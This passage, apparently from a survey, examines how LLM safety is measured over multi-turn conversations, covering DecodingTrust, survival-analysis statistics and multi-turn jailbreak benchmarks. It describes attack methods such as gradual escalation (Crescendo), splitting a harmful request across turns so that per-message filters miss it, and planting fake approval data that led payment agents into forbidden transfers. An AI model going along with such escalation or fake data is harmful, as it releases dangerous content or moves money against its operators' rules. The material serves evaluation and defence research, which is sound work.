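Small changes in wording mattered too. In another test, a user confided news, such as a friend's divorce, and then asked the model about passing it on. GPT-4 sometimes revealed news shared "confidentially" but not news shared "in confidence". When the question asked whether it was appropriate to tell the other person, neither model revealed anything in any run.

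### Who writes the history

In all of these tests, Wang and colleagues prepared the history in advance, and the item ended when the model answered the final question. If GPT-3.5 revealed a password, they recorded the reply in the results but never included it in a later prompt. The next item began with another prepared history, in which the assistant behaved well or badly as the researchers had planned.

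In DecodingTrust's tests, GPT-3.5 sometimes leaked information without any bad examples, and a single bad example was enough to make it leak everything. In a real conversation, its own first leak might serve as that example and make further leaks more likely. GPT-4 leaked nothing without bad examples, so it would have been less likely to start this process. DecodingTrust measures the first failure separately from the response to a failure already in the context. It doesn't test whether the first leads to the second, and the two rates can't simply be combined, because a reply the model wrote itself may differ from the researchers' tidy example.

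The DecodingTrust tests cover part of repeated conditioning. They show that replies attributed to the assistant can change what it does next, which must happen if a model's own words are to affect its later behavior. But the tests can't measure how often a model would write such replies itself, or whether it would recover after one.

There are two partial exceptions, both in how Wang and colleagues built their datasets. For the toxicity test, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue the 1,200 toxic prompts 25 times each. They split the resulting sentences in half and kept the most toxic second halves as new prompts. GPT-4 therefore received some of its own text as input, but as the start of a new test, without the exchange that had produced it. With the benign system prompt, GPT-4 was less toxic on the new prompts than on the old ones (an expected maximum toxicity of 0.24, against 0.38). Wang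 and colleagues think this is because the new prompts were so offensive that the models refused more often.

The other exception is in adversarial robustness. Wang and colleagues used attack algorithms to tailor misleading texts to three smaller open models, then sent the finished texts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was 78% accurate on an older set of adversarial texts and 56% accurate on those tailored to Alpaca-7B, one of the open models. An attacker who could adjust the texts in response to GPT-4's answers might well have lowered its accuracy further.

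### Costs and limitations

Running all eight DecodingTrust perspectives cost about $9,000 for GPT-4 and $517 for GPT-3.5. The adversarial demonstrations accounted for nearly half of the GPT-4 cost. Their prompts averaged about 620 tokens, compared with 60 for the privacy prompts, because most of them included a long list of examples that the researchers had written beforehand.

Wang and colleagues list four limitations. OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on, which made it hard to explain failures or know which inputs were really unfamiliar to the models. Judgments about toxicity, bias and morality are subjective, and the researchers did not check how well their metrics matched human opinions. The results apply only to particular versions of the two models. Finally, malicious users could exploit the published prompts, or developers could train their models to pass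 the tests, so the researchers planned to keep newly generated prompts private. None of these limitations concerns how models behave over a conversation, even though the paper discusses dialogue at length and treats a model's chat history as a source of risk.

DecodingTrust's toxicity scores depend on Perspective API, which its owners will switch off after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, researchers will need another judge model to add a new model to the DecodingTrust toxicity table, and its scores won't be directly comparable with those from 2023. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service had also changed over time without version numbers.

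### Successors up to 2026

DecodingTrust won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *MMDT* (2025) later applied the same approach to models that generate or interpret images, and *VMDT* (2025) did so for video. As in DecodingTrust, no model tested in *MMDT* came out ahead on every perspective.

A bigger change came in 2026 with a platform for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email and payment services. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the platform as a response to real incidents in which attackers manipulated agents into harmful actions, such as leaking the keys that give access to online services. Several members of the original DecodingTrust team co-wrote the paper, as did Percy Liang, who led the work on HELM.

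The project page for the DecodingTrust agent platform lists 14 domains and more than 50 simulated environments, including imitations of Google Workspace, PayPal and Slack. An automated attacker looks for weaknesses by planting malicious instructions in prompts, tools or the environment itself. Because the environment is interactive, an agent's actions can affect what it reads next, which was impossible in the 2023 tests. But the platform is designed for studying attacks on agents, so it does not directly replace a test of how a chatbot changes over a long conversation with one user.

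Bo Li, a senior author of both projects, introduced the platform in a talk in December 2025. In *Guarding the Age of Agents*, Li (2025) argued that securing the model is only a small part of protecting an agent, because attackers can also reach the agent through its tools, environment and stored memories.

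## What independent test prompts can and cannot reveal about a conversation

A test made of separate prompts can estimate how often a model's first reply goes wrong. Estimating the chance that a whole conversation goes wrong also requires knowing how the risk changes from turn to turn, which a single-pass score doesn't measure. Assuming that the risk stays the same can make the estimate far too low or far too high.

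### Hazard and survival

Call a reply a failure if it is unsafe, wrong, or whatever else the evaluator wants to count. The *hazard* at turn $t$, written $h_t$, is the chance of a first failure at that turn among conversations that have not yet failed. If $N$ is the turn of the first failure, then

$$h_t=\Pr(N=t\mid N\ge t).$$

To get through $T$ turns without a failure, a conversation must survive turn 1, then turn 2 given that it survived turn 1, and so on. Multiplying these chances and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one failure:

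$$F(T)=1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

With hazards of 10% and 20%, for example, 90% of conversations survive the first turn and 80% of those survive the second. That leaves 72%, so $F(2)$ is 28%.

Each $h_t$ is conditional on the conversation having survived the earlier turns, so this formula doesn't assume that turns are independent. Someone makes that assumption when they replace every $h_t$ with $h_1$, the only hazard that a single-pass test can estimate.

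Even $h_1$, the first-turn risk, can be estimated only if the test prompts resemble the messages people open conversations with and are sent under the same system prompt. Many of DecodingTrust's prompts don't meet these conditions, and its toxicity scores use the worst of 25 completions, so the scores overstate the first-turn risk for ordinary users for both reasons.

Test items that include a prepared history don't measure the hazard at a later turn either, meaning the chance that a model fails at that turn after no earlier failures. Some DecodingTrust prompts include examples of an assistant leaking secrets, so their histories already contain failures. Examples of refusals come closer, but a model that had really gone three turns without failing might have given less firm replies than the prepared ones.

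### Two conversations with the same first-turn score

Suppose the hazard is 1% at every turn. A single-pass test with realistic prompts would correctly measure a failure rate of 1%. Over 50 turns, the chance of at least one failure is $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%. The model is no worse at turn 50 than at turn 1. The whole increase is an *exposure effect*, a rise in risk that comes only from having more turns.

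Now take two models and ten turns. The first has a constant hazard of 2%, so 18.3% of its conversations contain a failure. The second also starts at 2%, but its hazard rises by two percentage points per turn and reaches 20% at the tenth. Its total is

$$1-(0.98\times0.96\times0.94\times\cdots\times0.80)=69.5\%.$$

These two models would get the same score on a single-pass test. Of the second model's 69.5%, 2 points come from the first turn, about 16 from having more turns in which to fail, and the other 51 from the rise in its chance of failing on each turn.

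Some or all of those 51 points may be an *interaction effect*, meaning that earlier parts of the conversation changed the chance of failure. But if users keep their worst requests until the end, the hazard rises even when the model would have failed just as often on the same requests sent separately.

### When a few prompts cause most of the failures

A first-turn failure rate can also lead someone to overestimate how many conversations contain a failure. Suppose each conversation lasts ten turns and stays on the subject of its opening prompt. For 10% of opening prompts, the model has a 50% chance of failing at each turn, and for the rest it never fails. The first-turn failure rate is 5%, and someone who treated the turns as independent would predict that 40% of conversations contain a failure. The true figure is about 10%, because nearly all the conversations that start from the bad prompts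 contain a failure and none of the others do.

In this example, the hazard across all conversations falls from 5% at the first turn to 2.6% at the second and 0.01% at the tenth. It falls because the vulnerable conversations fail early and drop out of the group still at risk, not because any conversation becomes safer. Medical statisticians call this depletion of the susceptibles, and *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* links it to several problems in comparing the hazards of treated and untreated patients.

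There is a general rule behind the example. Let $p$ be the hazard of one conversation, constant over its turns but different from one conversation to the next. Then

$$F(T)=1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^T\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^T,$$

because $(1-p)^T$ is a convex function of $p$ (this is Jensen's inequality). Unequal but constant risks therefore never produce more failing conversations than the independence formula predicts from the first-turn rate, and usually produce fewer. So if an evaluator observes *more* failing conversations than $1-(1-h_1)^T$, by more than chance would explain, the hazard must have risen in at least some of them. Fewer failing conversations would settle nothing, since the hazard might have risen in some conversations while concentration kept the total down.

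Real failures do seem to be concentrated in certain prompts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from an attack that retried each of 159 harmful prompts many times. For a prompt with chance $p$ of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries closely followed $1-(1-p)^k$. Averaged over prompts, that chance rose much more slowly for most models, because a small group of prompts had a tiny $p$ and needed a very large number of tries to succeed. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt succeeded within the number of tries allowed, so no such group slowed the average.

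Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent about 225 risky prompts to four models, three times each at a temperature of zero. The average failure rate was 14.4%, but 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. If each attempt had independently carried a 14.4% risk of failure, about 63% of pairs would have had none. The worst model failed 32% of the time but had no failures on roughly two-thirds of the prompts, twice the share expected if its failures were independent.

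Broadwater argues that benchmarks such as HELM underestimate risk by sampling each prompt only once or a few times, and reports that estimated failure probabilities rose with the number of samples. This rise is puzzling because, under the paper's own assumption of independent trials, the expected proportion of failures doesn't depend on the number of samples. Only the share of prompts that have failed at least once should grow. Repeated sampling is still valuable because it shows which prompts fail occasionally and which fail every time. One sample per prompt can't distinguish a model that fails 5% of the time on every prompt from the model in the example above, although their ten-turn totals differ by a factor of four.

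### Estimating survival from conversations of different lengths

The direct way to find the later hazards is to record conversations and note where each one first fails. But conversations end at different points. One that stops safely after two turns provides evidence about turns 1 and 2 and none about turn 3. Statisticians call such a conversation *right-censored*.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, counts each conversation for as long as it lasts. If $n_u$ conversations are still going at turn $u$ without an earlier failure, and $d_u$ of them fail there, the estimated chance of surviving through turn $t$ is

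$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_u}{n_u}\right).$$

Here is an invented example with 100 conversations.

| Turn | Still at risk | First failures | Estimated hazard | Estimated survival | Ended safely after this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 96.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 91.2% | 16 |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 10% | 82.1% | 14 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 73.9% | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 15% | 62.8% | 17 |

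Of the 100 conversations, 21 failed, but the estimated risk of failure over five turns is 37.2%. Using 21% as the five-turn risk would assume that the 62 conversations that stopped safely before turn 5 would have stayed safe if they had continued, and we don't know whether they would have.

The Kaplan–Meier figure assumes that conversations that stop are like those that continue, which could easily be false. If users tend to give up after a firm refusal, the remaining conversations are those in which the model is wavering, and the later hazards will look too high. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of turns in advance. The estimate for turn 5 is also imprecise because it is based on three failures among 20 conversations.

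### What survival studies have found

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, used survival analysis to study when models first answer a factual question incorrectly under repeated challenge. They kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, then challenged it with up to eight scripted follow-ups, such as an appeal to expert authority or a suggested wrong answer. Their data covered nine models and 36,951 turns. In 88 of the 140 conversations they held back to test a warning system, the model gave an incorrect answer within the eight follow-ups. A single-pass test would have given all 140 full marks.

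They conclude that the risk of failure is not constant and describe it as accelerating. Their formal tests mostly concern whether each predictor's effect changes over the conversation, so the tests are weaker evidence about whether the risk itself rises. The most striking predictor was an abrupt change in meaning from one user message to the next, which sharply raised the risk.

The running total of such changes, on the other hand, appeared to protect the model. This result needs caution because the total can only grow while a conversation survives, so longer conversations will tend to have higher totals whether or not the total has any protective effect. The paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the highest totals as failing sooner, which is hard to reconcile with protection.

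In a much larger study, the hazard dropped steeply. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave AI agents a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on self-control. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one marshmallow and stop, or wait for two at the end. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, 6.2% took the marshmallow at the first step. If that rate had held among the remaining runs at every step, about 72% would have given in by the end. The reported total was 17.6% (the paper's raw counts give 16.6%), so extrapolating from the first step would have overestimated the risk about fourfold.

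Part of this drop probably comes from depletion. The researchers assigned the agents different personas, and the odds of giving in at any step were more than eight times higher for a "child" than for an "adult". Runs with impatient personas would therefore fail early and leave the patient ones. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral had a second wave of failures late on. A test of only the first step would detect Gemini's early failures but miss the late wave. Taking a marshmallow early isn't a safety failure, so hazard curves for harmful requests may have different shapes.

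A recent dispute about AI agents shows how hard it is to interpret a falling hazard. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's hazard is constant for each minute a task would take a human, so its success rate decays exponentially with task length. Ord withdrew this suggestion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found falling hazards for every model.

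Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that the curves can't support this conclusion. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same falling curve, and so can a mixture in which every task's hazard rises. Running each task several times helps to separate these possibilities, because it shows how much the tasks differ. Zhao cites an earlier finding that, in data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, 83% of sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Using such agreement between runs, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling average hazard for five leading models in one METR dataset. The result relies on several assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in a newer dataset it changed depending on how METR had obtained the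 human times.

A tester can run each scripted conversation ten times instead of running ten times as many scripts once. If the same few scripts keep failing, then a drop over time in the failure rate among conversations that haven't yet failed probably occurs because the scripts most likely to fail have already dropped out.

### Other ways to score a trajectory

Any-turn failure, the turn of first failure and the survival curve do not measure what happens after a model first fails. An evaluator may also want to know how bad the worst reply was, whether the final reply was acceptable, and whether the model *recovered*, meaning it returned to acceptable replies after a failure.

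A common alternative is to plot the *failure rate*, the share of all conversations in which the reply at a given turn fails. Salmani and Lewis's averages for each depth of a conversation are failure rates. The failure rate includes conversations that have already failed and the hazard does not, though the two are easily confused. Suppose 100 conversations run for ten turns and exactly 10 replies fail at each turn, so the failure rate is always 10%. If the same 10 conversations fail each time, the hazard is 10% at turn 1 and zero afterward, and only 10% of conversations ever fail. If a different 10 fail each time and recover at the next turn, the hazard climbs to 100% by turn 10, and every conversation has failed once.

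In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) report several of these measures for models that read both text and images. Their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave at least one unsafe reply in 68% of test dialogues and failed on the last reply in 44%. After they trained it on multi-turn attacks, the figures fell to 28% and 3%. Judged only by its final replies, the trained model would seem almost perfectly safe, even though more than a quarter of its dialogues contained an unsafe reply.

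Survival figures also depend on what counts as a failure. Hu and colleagues had a judge model score safety from −3 to 3 and counted any score below 2 as a failure. But under the judge's instructions, a bare refusal, with no explanation or alternative, scores 0 or 1, so refusing a dangerous request could count as a failure. The trained model's estimated survival through ten turns was 80% with the cutoff at 0, 71% with the cutoff at 2, and 42% when anything short of a perfect score counted as a failure. The trained model beat the base model at every cutoff, so that comparison is much more reliable than any single survival figure.

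Whether a model returns to a correct answer after abandoning it can matter as much as whether it keeps that answer throughout. In a second study, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put similar follow-ups to nine reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude 4.5 averaged 86% accuracy across the eight follow-up rounds but abandoned a correct answer at least once in 347 of 664 conversations (52%). In 173 of these it stayed wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to the right answer, and in another 94 it switched back and forth. GPT-5.1 abandoned a correct answer in only 33 of 578 conversations.

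Because average accuracy hides such patterns, Li and colleagues also used a position-weighted score,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}s_i\gamma^i,\qquad 0<\gamma<\tfrac12,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct, counting the initial answer as number 0. With $\gamma$ below one half, each answer outweighs all the later ones combined, so the conversation that fails later always scores higher. If $\gamma$ is 0.4, one mistake at the first follow-up costs 0.4 points, and mistakes at all seven remaining follow-ups cost about 0.27. The score thus prefers a model that collapses at the second follow-up and never recovers to one that slips once and corrects itself. That may suit an evaluator who thinks early mistakes destroy trust, but it would be a strange way to choose a medical assistant whose patients act on the last thing it tells them.

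### Why a conversation may go worse than a single prompt

Multi-turn tests often produce much worse results than single-turn tests. This gap has at least four possible causes: more chances to fail, harder messages later on, a user who adapts, and the influence of the model's own earlier replies. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that conversation itself makes models less safe, and an evaluator needs a different control for each cause.

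A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. To control for this in a ten-turn conversation, the tester sends the opening message ten times, each time with an empty history, and records whether any reply fails. Doing this for many opening messages gives a baseline failure rate for ten attempts that accounts for some prompts being riskier than others. The control also gives both conditions the same number of attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) raises the concern that one multi-turn attack may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget. The tester should use the real product's temperature, not zero.

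A model can fail many more multi-turn tests than single-turn ones simply because each dialogue gives it more chances to fail. Hu and colleagues found that a version of the 7B model trained with TIS, a safety method based on single-turn data, passed 82.5% of single-turn safety tests and 36.7% of multi-turn ones. They attribute such drops to the combination of longer conversations and stronger attacks. But the two kinds of test also have different pass marks. A single reply passes with a perfect score of 3, while a dialogue passes if its replies average at least 2.8. In a six-turn dialogue, which is about the typical length, that means losing no more than one point in total. If each reply had an independent 82.5% chance of a perfect score, between 32% and 72% of six-turn dialogues would pass, depending on how many points each lapse cost. The observed 36.7% is within that range, so the drop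 alone doesn't show that the conversation history made the model less safe, though it may well have.

A model may fail more often late in a conversation because the later messages are harder. To check, the tester can put all the user's content into one prompt and send it in a new conversation. If the model fails as often on this prompt as at the end of the original conversation, the content alone can explain the failures. If it fails less often, something about the conversation matters, though perhaps only because a harmful request is easier to recognize when all its parts appear together. When the messages make sense in any order, the tester can also shuffle them, as Li and colleagues did with their eight follow-ups, so that the harshest one doesn't always come last.

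A real or simulated user can adapt to a refusal by trying another approach. Fixing the conversation history removes this ability, but it also removes the model's own replies. To isolate the effect of the user's adaptation, the tester needs an intermediate version in which the user's messages are scripted and the model writes its own replies, as in both studies of factual questions. The difference between results from that version and from one with a user who can adapt shows how much adaptation adds. Scripted messages become less natural as the conversation goes on, so the scripted version may understate the danger from a user who simply follows the conversation.

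To test for repeated conditioning, the effect of a model's own earlier replies on its later ones, the tester keeps the user's messages, replaces the earlier replies with neutral or refusing ones, and compares how often the final reply fails. Neutral replacements show how much the original replies contributed to the failures, and refusals show whether refusing earlier would have prevented them. The replacements should be about as long as the originals to keep the context length similar. They must also fit the next user message, which is difficult if the replacement is a refusal and the user then thanks the assistant for its instructions.

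The first of these controls concerns the chance of at least one failure over the whole conversation, while the other three are easiest to apply to the reply at one chosen turn. The results of the four controls therefore won't necessarily add up to the full gap.

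## Escalation when a harmful request is spread over several turns

A student can get an answer from a homework assistant without asking for it directly. The student can ask which method applies, then how it works on a similar problem, then whether an intermediate step is right, and finally whether a certain number looks plausible. An assistant instructed not to reveal answers might reply to all four messages because none is a direct request for the answer, even though its replies together reveal it.

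A safety filter can miss a dangerous request in the same way. Suppose it gives each user message a risk score $r$ and blocks any message that scores above a threshold $\theta$. A whole conversation gets through if

$$\max_t r(u_t)\le\theta,$$

even if $r(u_1,\dots,u_T)$, the score for all the messages read together, is far above $\theta$. Lowering the threshold is a poor solution, because the mild messages often look just like those of people with no harmful aim. A model's habit of refusing can fail for the same reason if its training examples mostly stated the harm in one message.

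Checking the whole conversation for risk can reduce unsafe replies, but it can also flag harmless questions. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) gave chatbots that answer patients' medical questions a classifier that read the full history and attached a warning to the user's message when it detected a risk. The rate of unsafe replies at the fourth turn of an attack fell from 78.8% to 26.6%. In a separate test, the classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless questions chosen for their superficial resemblance to unsafe ones.

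### What changes inside the model

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied a defense called circuit breakers. It uses single requests to retrain a model so that the internal activity behind harmful text no longer leads to a usable answer. In earlier work by its developers, unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Against Crescendo, an attack that moves gradually from harmless questions toward a harmful one, the success rate was 54.2%, not much below the 64.2% for the same model without the defense. The 3.8% and 54.2% come from different experiments, though, and the Crescendo attacker could take ten turns and back up and try again ten times.

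To find out why the defense failed, the Microsoft team examined five conversations in which the attack succeeded. They trained a classifier to tell harmful single-turn exchanges from harmless ones by the model's internal activity, and it was more than 99% accurate. They then applied it to the final, harmful reply in each conversation, keeping the reply fixed and varying how many earlier turns they gave the model. The more turns they included, the less of the reply the classifier labeled harmful. The drop was usually sharpest with the first turn added.

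Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that in three small models, internal activity at the end of the user's message separated harmful from harmless conversations better as an attack went on. The separation was generally weaker when they removed the history or compressed it into one message. At first this looks like the opposite of the earlier result, but they looked at the user's message instead of the reply, and their most reliable signal came from multi-turn conversations. Both results would make sense if the model represents the harm in a form that a detector trained on single requests doesn't recognize. This is still a hypothesis, since one study rests on five conversations and the other on correlations.

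### How large the gap is

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) reported that human testers using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that automated single-turn attacks beat less than 10% of the time.

Results for newer models are more mixed. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, and the models together received 6,986 multi-turn attacks. From single-turn to multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models, by as much as 35 percentage points. An earlier Cisco study of open models had found only increases, of two to ten times, according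 to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

Conley and Chang describe their results as comparative, not causal. The single-turn and multi-turn tests used different sets of attacks, so a difference between their results may reflect the choice of attacks as much as the number of turns. The results also depend heavily on model settings. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate by 45 points.

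Single-turn scores partly predict multi-turn safety. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), model rankings on the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.73, but GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. Single-turn and multi-turn results can also change differently between versions of one model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled single-turn harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

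*CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models that play characters, using dialogues of different lengths. The share of dialogues with an unsafe reply rose from 9.8% with one turn to 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. Of the failures, 83.6% first appeared after the opening turn, and 15.9% did not appear until turn 6 or 7.

The number of turns alone could explain most of the pattern in these figures, without any rise in the risk per turn. If the percentages for first failures describe the seven-turn dialogues, as they appear to, about 4.6% of those dialogues failed at the first turn. A constant 4.6% risk per turn would make 28.2% fail by the seventh, almost exactly the observed total. The implied risk for dialogues that have not yet failed peaks at about 6% at turns 2 and 3 and falls to about 3% at turns 6 and 7, perhaps because the most vulnerable dialogues have already failed.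 Even if risk does not build up, a one-turn test would miss most of these failures.

### When the attacker reacts

In their main experiment, Sheoran and Hao took 466 medical questions that a chatbot should handle cautiously and followed each with three messages of growing pressure. They report the failure rate at each turn, so exposure can't explain the results.

| Model tested | Follow-up messages | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
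|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Written in advance | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reworded after each reply, with the tactics in a fixed order | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Written freely after each reply | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written freely after each reply | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly in how often they gave unsafe replies to the first question. By the fourth message, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies 19 times as often as Claude. GPT-4o-mini played the attacker against both models. Claude became safer under pressure, and it explicitly described the user's messages as manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth.

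With GPT-4.1-mini, rewording the scripted messages made almost no difference by turn 4, but letting the attacker choose its tactics in response to the model's replies added about 20 points. The rise from 35% to 59% with scripted messages could come from more insistent wording, the conversation history, or both, because Sheoran and Hao didn't send the later messages without the earlier ones. GPT-4o-mini was both the attacker and the judge, and it counted partly unsafe replies as failures.

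Simulated attackers can also refuse to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing the attacker, declined to write the fourth message in 54% of conversations. The test software passed these refusals on as if they were user messages, which invalidated the results for the later turns.

### SafeDialBench

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded conversations instead of a live attacker. It has 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English, each three to ten turns long, on 22 subjects from sports to financial technology. Annotators wrote the user's messages while chatting with GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, and steered each dialogue with one of seven attack methods, such as role play or a false argument. Experts then reviewed every dialogue twice.

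Nineteen models replied to these recorded histories at a temperature of zero. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on three abilities: recognizing a risk, handling it, and keeping to a safe position under pressure. Each dialogue received its lowest score from any turn, and anything below 7 counted as a successful attack. Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the highest attack success rate, at 69.6%, and ChatGPT-4o had the lowest. In dialogues based on false arguments, safety scores fluctuated for three turns and fell markedly after the fourth. On a sample of 100 dialogues, the judge agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time.

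Using the lowest score gives longer dialogues more chances to fail. The cutoff of 7 also matters a great deal, because most of the models' average scores lie between 6.6 and 8.3. Averaged over all six safety categories and three abilities, Baichuan2-7B-Chat scores slightly higher than ChatGPT-4o (7.44 against 7.33), even though it has the worst success rate and ChatGPT-4o has the best. Anyone choosing between the two models should look at the distribution of scores before relying on either measure.

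SafeDialBench never puts a tested model's replies into later prompts, so it is a single-pass evaluation with long prompts. The drop after turn 4 therefore shows that a single-pass test can detect some of the danger in an escalating conversation if someone has written the conversation beforehand. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the conversation history, because the annotators also made the later messages more dangerous.

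### How many tries the attacker gets

Multi-turn attacks usually interact with the model far more than single-prompt attacks do. *MT-JailBench* measured the effect by running five multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 interactions per request and then with at most ten and no restarts. Against GPT-4o, the success rate of one method fell from 64.8% to 30.8%. Another method, Crescendo, barely depended on the larger budget, succeeding 74.2% of the time with it and 79.3% with the smaller one.

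The choice of judge had an even larger effect on some methods. One method's reported success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% using its own judge, but the rate fell to 17.6% when three judges all had to agree. With both the smaller budget and the stricter judging, success rates against GPT-4o ranged from 17.6% to 67.3%, and methods that had looked strongest lost their lead.

An attack that prepared many different strategies in advance did no better in the end than one that ran a single strategy repeatedly with some randomness in the wording. The apparent benefit of a more varied plan also came partly from making more attempts. *MT-JailBench* compares multi-turn methods only with one another, so its results don't show what share of the gap with single-turn tests comes from extra attempts.

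*SEMA-Auto* (2026) proposes scoring only the last reply, on the grounds that an attacker who can succeed at any of $N$ turns should be compared with a single-turn attacker who gets $N$ attempts. This puts single-turn and multi-turn attackers on equal terms, but it ignores earlier harmful replies that the attacker fails to notice. A company worried about what its chatbot tells people would still want to count those.

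*MultiBreak* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims and gave each attack one attempt. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. This is better evidence than a comparison that gives one kind of attack more attempts, but a separate attack generator wrote the single-turn prompts, and it may have been weaker than the multi-turn generator.

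### Replaying real attacks both ways

The best evidence against a general multi-turn advantage comes from *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), which replayed 4,371 attacks from a public contest on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Contest participants competed for a $6,500 prize fund by trying to talk an AI payment agent at a simulated bank into sending money where its rules didn't allow. The multi-turn version sent all of an attacker's messages in order, and the single-turn version sent only the last. An attack succeeded if the payment went through, which software could check without a judge.

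These results cover the three levels of the contest where the rules allowed payments to some recipients but not others, and where only the model could prevent a forbidden payment.

| Type of attack | Forbidden payments, single-turn | Forbidden payments, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fake system data | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| All other types | 9 of 37,140 | 18 of 35,335 |
| Total | 10 of 39,324 | 130 of 37,518 |

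In the totals, multi-turn attacks appear about 14 times as likely to succeed, but 111 of the 130 successes came from 103 attempts in just eight contest sessions, all using false evidence that the bank had already approved the recipient. These attempts worked on seven of the models and failed on the other seven. Among the remaining types of attack, successes doubled from 9 to 18, which could easily be chance because one persistent participant can account for several. Uchibeke suggests reporting multi-turn results by technique, since a few similar attacks can produce a large average effect.

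The replay method could bias the comparison in either direction. The contestants wrote their messages in response to a different agent's replies and couldn't adapt to the new models, so the multi-turn results may understate the threat. However, sending only the last message is a weak form of single-turn attack. The group with false evidence has 1,441 multi-turn runs but only 532 single-turn ones (38 attempts on 14 models), probably because the other attempts presented the false evidence in an earlier message, which the single-turn version left out.

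The study also covers only payments, which may differ from requests for harmful information. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the payment check tested in another part of the study, but has released the data and analysis code so that others can recompute the results.

Because software had recorded every payment, Uchibeke could also audit two judge models that read the same transcripts. Their pooled agreement was 0.772 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge found 99.1% of the confirmed outcomes, and the other found 64.4%. At one level of the contest, kappa was only 0.167, although payments there were so rare that a few disagreements could have lowered it sharply. Most of the confirmed outcomes came from levels outside the comparison above, so the audit is weak evidence of how the judges handled those 140 forbidden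 payments. But it does show that two capable judges can give very different failure rates for the same conversations, which is a serious problem for tests with no payment record to check against.

### Putting the conversation into one prompt

Some multi-turn attacks also work as a single prompt. *M2S* (2025) found that single prompts made from multi-turn attacks can match or exceed the success of the originals. Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted each of their five conversations into one user message, including the model's earlier replies. The attacks generally still worked, and the model's internal activity was almost the same. In these five conversations, the content of the history mattered, but presenting it as a dialogue made little difference.

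A better single-pass benchmark could catch these failures by including condensed attacks and recorded histories. It could also estimate the effect of extra attempts by sending the same prompt many times. Neither method requires a live conversation, and both would take much less compute than having an attacker model talk to every new system.

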